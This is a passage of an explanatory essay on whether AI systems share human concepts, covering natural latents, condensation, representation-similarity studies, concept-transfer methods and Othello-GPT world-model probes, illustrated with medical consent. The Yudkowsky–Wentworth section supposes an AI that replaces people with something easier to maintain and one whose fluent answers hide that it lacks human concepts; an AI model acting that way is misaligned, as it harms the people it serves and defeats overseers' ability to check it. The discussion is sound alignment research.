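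Even with a sensible division, there may be no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if the same fact can be computed with certainty from either X₁ or X₂, and the two are independent once that fact is known. Two sisters' heights are correlated, for example, but no fact that can be computed exactly from either height alone explains the correlation. Everyday concepts don't fit the conditions neatly either. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that concepts such as cars and trees will turn out to be structures of several latents, some of which are natural only once others are known.

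When the theorem does apply, it proves that a translation exists but gives no way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. An AI that just stored the first word would satisfy the theorem, because the topic is a function of that word, but the person could have worked out the topic without the AI. If M is instead a billion numbers, the function from M to L might be too long for anyone to write down or learn from examples.

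### Quine's objection

The most basic objection to any such project comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit just as well, as long as the linguist adjusts the translation of other words, such as "same", to match. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, is that incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

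Wentworth and Lorell cite a later paper by Quine for the related problem that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. Their theorem partly answers this problem by requiring more than agreement on predictions. If both latents mediate and one is also redundant, at least the redundant one has a counterpart in the other model.

However, the theorem doesn't settle what a concept refers to. A rabbit is present exactly when undetached rabbit parts are, so the two variables carry the same information and the theorem can't distinguish them. This may not matter for an AI told to keep a rabbit safe, since it can hardly harm the parts without harming the rabbit.

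Quine's example of hearts and kidneys is more worrying. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so a variable for "has a heart" and one for "has kidneys" are interchangeable in every prediction that the person and the AI agree on. But if the AI learns to build creatures, it could make one with a heart and no kidneys, and it would then matter which variable the translation used. The guarantee only covers situations where the person and the AI share predictions, and an AI that changes the world enough can create situations it doesn't cover.

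### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another formal account of shared concepts. It starts from the questions someone wants to answer, whereas natural latents start from two observations. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by comparing concepts to well-organised notebooks at an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the total amount of text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, a separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice.

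Kirchner works this out for three words that share a topic. The topic takes 1 bit, and each word takes 1 more bit once the topic is known. Suppose someone asks for the first two words, which together contain 3 bits.

| How the notebooks are organised | Bits fetched |
|---|---|
| Each word has its own notebook, with no shared topic | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| One notebook holds the topic, tagged with all three words | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
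| The topic notebook is tagged only with words two and three | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The second arrangement is the only one in which the notebooks fetched for any possible question contain exactly the information that question requires. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. He proved that if two arrangements of the same data are both perfect, then for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in the set contain the same information in both arrangements. Each arrangement may divide that information among its notebooks differently. He also proved an approximate version, with more complicated error terms.

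Condensation and natural latents are closely related. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation can also handle concepts at several levels. In their main example, points on a plane fall into four clusters and the clusters fall into two groups, and condensation has a separate latent for each level. But a perfect condensation requires that each latent can be worked out from any single item it helps to explain. This is the same redundancy requirement as before, so the sisters' heights would be a problem here too.

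Eisenstat thinks that Wentworth's theory makes concepts too objective, as though there were one correct way to represent the world. He wants to explain what minds have in common without assuming this. Demski observes that wherever perfect condensation is possible, Eisenstat's mathematics still picks out one correct set of latents, apart from how one encodes them. Demski also lists some limits of the theory. Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of computing with it. The rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the results that follow from it.

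Condensation has no procedure for finding good concepts either, but it provides a score, which Kirchner applied to activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On the openings of children's stories, a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, scored better than random directions. One of its features responded to "once upon a time there was a", a concept that spans the whole opening. But on random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner doesn't think this shows that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, because the experiment divided the text by word position, and "the fourth word" has no consistent meaning when a stretch can start mid-sentence. Kirchner also hadn't yet tested the result that matters most for sharing concepts, that two high-scoring sets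 of concepts agree.

### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on alien concepts

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how much of this will hold for AI more capable than people. Yudkowsky has argued for years that such AI would probably kill everyone. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took that description as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

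In the extreme case, nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the AI's ontology. Then nobody can give the AI human values, and it can't reliably follow instructions, because it has no faithful representation of what the words mean. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something easier to maintain. In such a world, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10% to 20%.

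Yudkowsky's reply to the essay was less extreme than his 2022 list. He expects some overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, because an AI acts by different means. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like a feeling of effort, so instead of one concept of easiness it might have seven, each for how well a particular method works on a problem. Yudkowsky admits that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. But he considers both human values and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, heavily reflective.

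Other participants tried to work out which concepts are reflective. One classed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Martin Randall disagreed about "marriage", because people give different weight to religion and to law. After a couple's annulment and divorce, a Catholic priest might say they were never married, while Randall would say they had been. Another participant pointed out that much of what people value is their own mental states, such as being happy or free from pain, and control over their own future.

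Wentworth separates the things people care about from their values. In the expression E[u(X) | do(a)], from his essay on the pointers problem, X represents those things and u determines how much each of them matters. He thinks the variables in X are probably natural abstractions, and has put the probability at 85% or more. He is less sure about u, mainly because values differ a lot between cultures. Two people can both understand freedom and security well and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and observing the world would not settle their disagreement.

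Lucius Bushnaq replied to Yudkowsky that human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people. It is efficient for an AI that has to predict people, or anything they strongly affect, to model them as pursuing goals, so it should have variables for those goals. Bushnaq also expects, with less confidence, that such an AI would represent what people would come to value if they thought about it more. When he watches a young cousin grow up, for example, he finds it useful to anticipate what the cousin will care about later.

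Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq answered that an AI would need both, since people also use their stated values to understand themselves and act partly on that understanding. Similarly, knowing the right answers to a mathematics test helps in predicting students' mistakes. He added that none of this gives the AI a reason to share the values it represents.

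Bushnaq's argument seems right about a large class of reflective concepts. Although "easy to understand" may be an alien notion to an AI, whether a particular patient finds an explanation easy to understand is a fact about the AI's environment, and a system that writes explanations for patients has to predict it. His argument still depends on the AI finding it convenient to predict people by modeling their goals. Wentworth describes an AI that instead models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people, because they are made of the same fields, but it never uses a human concept in its reasoning. It could hold a conversation by simulating the effects of each sound it might make and choosing the sounds that lead to its goals. So fluent answers about consent wouldn't prove that it had a concept of consent that anyone could find.

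One participant said this would go wrong when people aren't present to approve or reject what the AI does. When they are present, the AI can predict their reactions from the fields. When they aren't, it has to rely on a learned stand-in for their approval, and nothing ensures that the stand-in matches what they would have said. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this, because simulating the world at that level would take far too much computation, and an AI with limited resources has to use summaries. The disagreement is about which summaries it will use.

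Yudkowsky separately worries that current training methods can't reliably aim an AI at any chosen target, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth agrees about current methods and places more hope in techniques such as retargeting a search process inside the AI.

### Judging the parts of consent

Builders can form rough expectations about each of their concepts by asking whether separate pieces of evidence would reveal the same underlying fact, and how far the concept's boundary depends on human judgement.

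| Concept | Separate evidence | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor disclosed the risk | A recording of the meeting; the patient's questions afterwards | How clear a warning has to be |
| The patient understood | How she repeats the risks back; how she prepares for them at home | How much understanding is enough |
| Somebody pressured her | Her employer's messages; what she tells a friend | Which kinds of pressure are acceptable |

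How much a patient understands affects what she asks, what she remembers and what she does when something goes wrong. Representing that understanding would help an AI predict patients, so builders have a reasonable chance of finding it in an AI that predicts them well. The AI is less likely to have a natural dividing line between enough understanding and too little, because doctors and courts draw that line and could draw it elsewhere. Builders would do better to look for the degree of understanding and set the threshold themselves. If the AI has learned from legal and medical texts, it may well represent the usual threshold too, but as a fact about what people in those texts decided.

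Pressure is a harder case. An employer's threat leaves traces in several places, but so does a family's distress, and people disagree about whether such distress invalidates a patient's agreement. The AI may represent both influences accurately but have no variable that groups them as these builders do. A probe for "coerced" could then fail even though the AI has all the information it needs to describe the situation. Separate probes for threats, dependence and fear would be a better start.

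## Measuring how alike two systems' concepts are

Separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar representations, which is part of the evidence for natural abstractions. How similar they look depends heavily on the measure, so a builder who wants to carry a concept such as coercion from one system to another needs to know what a given similarity score means.

### Comparing spaces with no shared axes

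The 17th number in one network's activation doesn't correspond to the 17th number in another's, and the two activations may differ in length. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items and compare how the items relate to one another within each network. If one network processes text and the other processes images, each item is an image with its caption.

For n items, each network yields an n × n table of similarities. An entry is usually the dot product of two activations, which stays the same if someone rotates the whole space. A common measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, shifts each table so that every row and column averages zero. It then compares the shifted tables K and L entry by entry:

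CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the tables match apart from scale and 0 if they are unrelated.

The shared-nearest-neighbour measure ignores most of the table. For each item i, it takes the k closest items in the first network, N₁(i), and the k closest in the second, N₂(i), and counts the overlap:

score = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average.

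Suppose two tiny networks each represent six words by a single number:

| Word | First network | Second network | Closest word in the first | Closest word in the second | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Wolf | No |
| Dog | 1 | 40 | Cat | Wolf | No |
| Wolf | 3 | 30 | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Axe | 10 | 230 | Saw | Saw | Yes |
| Saw | 12 | 240 | Hammer | Axe | No |
| Hammer | 13 | 200 | Saw | Axe | No |

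With k = 1, the networks give the same nearest neighbour for two of the six words, so the score is 0.33, compared with 0.2 by chance. With k = 2, every animal's neighbours are the other two animals and every tool's are the other two tools in both networks, so the score is 1. CKA gives 0.92 because the large gap between animals and tools dominates both tables. The scores differ because the networks have the same two groups but match poorly on the order within them, and each measure weights these two facts differently.

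### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate. It claims that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that produces them.

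Besides general reasons to expect convergence, Huh and colleagues give a formal argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. In this world, such a network ends up with a similarity between events a and b that equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Because images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and an image network and a text network end up with the same table. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and some sentences, such as a statement of belief in free speech, have no obvious image. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the two can converge.

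They first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to be more similar to the vision models.

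The scores only reached 0.16, which means that even a well-matched pair of models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, so the agreement is far above chance, though still far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is sensible, but the evidence depended on the choice of measure from the start.

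### Does the convergence survive closer tests?

A larger model can get a higher score without being more like the other model. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. The chance level of CKA rises with the length of the activations relative to the number of items, and in this comparison some activations were eight times as long as the list of items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, so the highest score among the 576 will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

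To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, found the best score over all layers again, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceeded at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score to (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it fell below τ. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability across the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

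That comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole set and uses numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. It joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two models share. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also generally rose with model size, and it ranked the pairs almost exactly as the nearest-neighbour measure did.

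You and colleagues then reduced the weight of a shared link if its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference made a link count for almost nothing, less than 6% of either score remained. They acknowledge that the method itself causes part of that drop. The increase with model size also flattened as they made the requirement stricter, which is more informative.

The number of items matters even more. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some are hardly related to it. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours in both models because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

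They tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models were much more stable in the same test. When k was always 1% of the set, agreement between the vision and language models stayed stable too. So the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is still fairly coarse.

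Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with DINOv2, and the line fitted to the original models predicted the new scores worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language prediction and common sense. The researchers used only vision models from the DINOv2 family, so a better vision model might still raise the scores.

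Richer captions closed only part of the gap. On a standard set of photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. By then, agreement was 83% to 92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but 51% to 58% when measured by ranking all pairwise distances. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they ranked distances only among photographs of the same kind of thing, agreement was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, higher than for the whole set, which fits that conclusion less well.

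*From Plato to Aristotle*, a review of these studies, notes that they use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a score depends on the test items as well as the models. A figure such as 0.16 is therefore hard to interpret without k, the number and type of items, the chance level, and the score for two models of the same kind. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, a gap that matters for AI systems that act.

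### Carrying concepts from one model to another

To find "coercion" in a new model, a builder needs a map between the two models' spaces, which a similarity score doesn't provide. The simplest candidate is a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a rotation works approximately even between language and vision models. For each word, the researchers took the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and they took the corresponding direction for each class in an image classifier. A single rotation fitted on some of the words also mapped other words roughly to the right place. Because a rotation preserves every distance, it can't be exact where distances differ between the two models.

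Atlas-Alignment uses this idea to avoid interpreting each new language model from scratch. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, start with an "atlas", a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B whose roughly 16,000 features already have labels in plain English. They run 500,000 texts through both the atlas and the new model. For each text, they record the strongest response of every feature, which gives a table A_c for the atlas and a table A_s for the new model. They then look for the matrix T that minimises

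‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes method. The constraint allows T to rotate or flip the space but not stretch it. T also drops some dimensions, because the atlas has more of them than the new model.

A builder looks for a concept by picking the atlas features whose labels fit it and mapping them through T, which scores every feature in the new model. In one example, Puri and colleagues combined atlas features about secrets and deception and found two related features in a Llama model. Adding the mapped direction to the model's activations also steers what it writes.

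They tested the method in three ways:

- **Preserving a concept.** For 100 random atlas features, they checked whether the mapped direction picked out the texts that activated the original feature. Average precision, which rewards putting the right texts at the top of the ranking, was 0.36 to 0.49 across the models and layers they report in most detail. Chance was 0.046, and the other methods stayed below 0.25.
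- **Finding a known feature.** They took 454 features of a Llama model with reliable descriptions and wrote texts to fit each description. They ran the texts through the atlas and mapped the result back into Llama. The right feature nearly always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space, scored 0.03.
- **Steering.** With ten concepts, and at the best strength they tried, steering several Llama layers at once closed 85% of the gap between the usual share of outputs that expressed the concept and all of them. Random directions closed less than 2%. In GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, steering one layer closed about 24%.

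The second result looks better than the first partly because Puri and colleagues kept only features with reliable descriptions. With an average precision below 0.5, the method could easily be wrong about an ordinary concept. Automated methods also produced the atlas labels, and if the label "coercion" is wrong in the atlas, it will be wrong in every model mapped onto the atlas.

Atlas-Alignment needs the same texts to pass through both models. A method called vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues describe in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), does without such pairs. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text encoder produces for whole passages. Each encoder gets its own adapter, and a shared network T turns the adapted embeddings into a common format. If u and v are two encoders' embeddings of the same passage, training should lead to

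T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v))

although the system never learns which u belongs to which v. Part of the training signal is that an embedding translated into the other space and back should end up where it began.

It is surprising that this works, because a wrong translation can also be reversible. In the table of six words, the first network's numbers have the same spacing from either end. Someone who saw only those spacings could swap cat with hammer, dog with saw and wolf with axe without noticing a mistake. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that translation without pairs depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the correspondence. Real embedding spaces are apparently asymmetric enough to make this possible.

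In one test, vec2vec translated embeddings into the space of an encoder called GTR. Among 8,192 candidate passages, the right one ranked first for 99% of the translations. The average cosine similarity between a translation and the true embedding was 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. Optimal transport, a standard alternative, reached 0.70 but almost never ranked the right passage first, placing it about 2,774th on average. The test passages came from the same collection as the training data, so the result doesn't show how well vec2vec works under a distribution shift.

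### Why agreement between models isn't enough

The optimal transport result shows that a translation can look close on average and still lose what distinguishes one item from another. An average score can also hide disagreement about a rare concept. Suppose a builder compares two models on 1,000 medical cases, ten of which involve coercion. If the models agree on all the neighbours of the other 990 cases and none of the neighbours of those ten, the nearest-neighbour score is still 0.99.

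Shared training data is another reason for caution. The language models in these comparisons learned from human text, and the vision models learned mostly from pictures of things people chose to photograph. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could also push models towards human-like representations. The agreement still has some use, because an AI trained on human records is more likely to have the concepts in those records. But it is weak evidence about a future system that learns mainly from its own actions or from scientific instruments.

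Models can also agree with one another but disagree with people. For example, most vision models picked the cat rather than the starfish as the odd one out, and a comparison among those models would have counted their shared mistake as agreement. In other areas, models do match people. Huh and colleagues found that colour similarities learned from images, or from text alone, roughly match how people perceive them. A builder can check whether a model matches people on a particular concept by replacing one of the two tables with people's similarity judgements.

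Even when a model's representation matches people's, the match doesn't show what the representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't resolve this. Suppose a feature responds to both an employer's threats and a family's distress. It might represent threats and sometimes misfire, or it might represent pressure of either kind. Finding exactly the same feature in two models wouldn't show which description is right.

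For consent, a builder should therefore score the coerced cases and their near misses separately from the other cases. If one model represents the patient whose employer threatens to fire her as similar to other patients under threat, and another represents her as similar to patients asking about sick pay, "coerced" may not translate between them, even if the overall score is high.

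## Finding out what world model a system has

A high similarity score between two models doesn't show what either one represents. A builder also has to examine each system separately to find out whether it has a world model and whether that model includes the things the builder cares about.

Instead of a world model, a system may have a set of shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer in familiar situations without tracking the situation itself. For example, an AI that judges consent by checking for a signature would be right about most hospital files but wrong about a patient who signed a form in a language she can't read. A system that represented how much she understood could get her case right and use the same variable to predict what she will ask after the operation.

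*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for video generators, learned simulators and predictive models. Researchers who test for world models also look for two different things, and finding one doesn't establish the other. Some look for a representation of the current state, such as the robot vacuum cleaner's position on its floor plan. Others look for knowledge of how the state changes when the robot turns left.

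### Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a world model inside a network used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are but not their current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The model received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible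 games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while small neural network probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. A probe this flexible might have computed the board state itself, but the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so training must have added most of the information.

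To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They let the network finish its computation, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. It would have made 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where shortcuts linking familiar sequences of moves to likely next moves would have been little help. On those boards, the network made 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

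### The network's own version of the board

The linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the colour of the disc on each square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A white disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction stands for "white". Linear probes worked very well once researchers used them to look for "mine" and "yours".

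Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks how much of the board a probe could get right without any knowledge of flips. A program that knew only who had placed each disc, and when, predicted 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Garg's linear probe for those colours reached 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the program reached 81% and the linear probe 98.6%. The probe therefore recovered about 92% of what was left to explain:

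(probe score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A builder who looks for coercion needs a similar baseline, such as a program that sees only the words in each case.

Researchers who traced the network's computation in 2024 found that it works out the board using many local rules, each tied to particular squares. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 was not the opponent's, but later layers usually correct the mistake. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an automated search for such neurons. It also summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to pick legal moves.

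So Othello-GPT has a world model made of shortcut rules. That world model is good enough if the rules together track the board in the positions that matter.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work provided. The similarity makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one network, but models can also share the same gaps.

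### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves may require very little knowledge of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

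Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. Let q(s) be the true state after a sequence s, and L(s) the set of continuations that the model accepts as possible. A model that has the right states should satisfy two conditions:

- **Compression:** if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂).
- **Distinction:** if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) and L(s₂) differ where the true continuations differ.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long. In the game with seven columns, two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one but not the other.

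The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues turned taxi trips into sequences, each with a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They then trained language models to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after randomly varying the street lengths, and one on random walks through the city.

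| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when two different routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, it usually allowed different continuations for each. Forcing detours by replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones also reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, even though the destination could always still be reached.

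The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. Occasional errors alone don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, they got a drawing much closer to Manhattan.

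The compression score is very strict. The same continuations are valid after any two routes to the same place, so a pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. This may be why the random-walk model scored only 0.50 but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours. A low compression score alone is therefore not a good measure of how badly a system will fail.

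In the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both conditions and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the version trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately. The random data were also much more plentiful for both Othello and the street map, so quantity could explain part of the difference. But on the street map, the varied shortest routes provided about ten times as many sequences as the plain ones and didn't improve compression, so the variety of the random data probably matters too.

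The two conditions also apply to consent. One patient may learn the risks from a video and another from her doctor. If they understand the risks equally well, the AI should predict the same answers from both to later questions. Two other patients may both say "I understand" when only one does. The difference might not show until a nurse asks what to do about a fever three days later, so a test of only the next sentence could miss it.

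### Orbits without gravity

A system might represent the right state and still not use it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by training a model further on small, invented tasks and observing how it generalises. A system that has learned a particular world model should generalise according to that world model's states.

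The researchers' main example parallels the step from Kepler, who could predict where planets would be, to Newton, whose laws also explained the forces that move them. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with R² above 0.9999. They then made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on these, the network often gave similar answers for very different states of the planets and different answers for similar states.

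They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a simpler learner the true state, the same search produced Newton's law every time.

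That comparison may be unfair, because the simpler learner received the planets' masses directly, while the positions given to the network may have contained too little information about those masses. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass if its sun is far heavier. The positions were also rounded to about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves our own Sun by only about a third of that. Missing masses would still not explain why three of the five formulas did not depend on distance.

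*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure remains unclear and takes that as its central research question. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation, so the failure doesn't show a limit of neural networks in general.

They also applied the method to Othello. Each small dataset gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that led to the same board, and its answers for different boards should usually differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a language model of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for same boards and 0.62 for different ones. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play hadn't helped with the new tasks. Training did improve the same-board score for other designs.

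The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. This is a clear example of a shortcut, since the original training required only the legal moves. The random labels make the different-board score harder to interpret, because anyone who understood Othello would also guess that nearly identical boards share a label. The random labels don't explain why two games with the same board got different answers.

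These results are compatible with the editing experiments. Othello-GPT's representation of the board affects its next move, but a similar network may not use its board representation when it learns a new task. In the case of consent, a hospital shouldn't assume that an AI that represents patients' understanding will use that representation in a new task, such as deciding who needs a second appointment.

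### What a capable agent must encode

The experiments so far concern particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead prove that any agent able to achieve enough long goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
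- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The chance P that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent always acts the same way when it has the same goal and history.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Someone who only observes what the agent does under different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each P, with an error of at most

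|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals, so the agent never has to state a probability. Suppose a robot can try to make a sticky door open either more than k times in 100 pushes or at most k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, its choices imply that it expects the door to open on about 70% of pushes.

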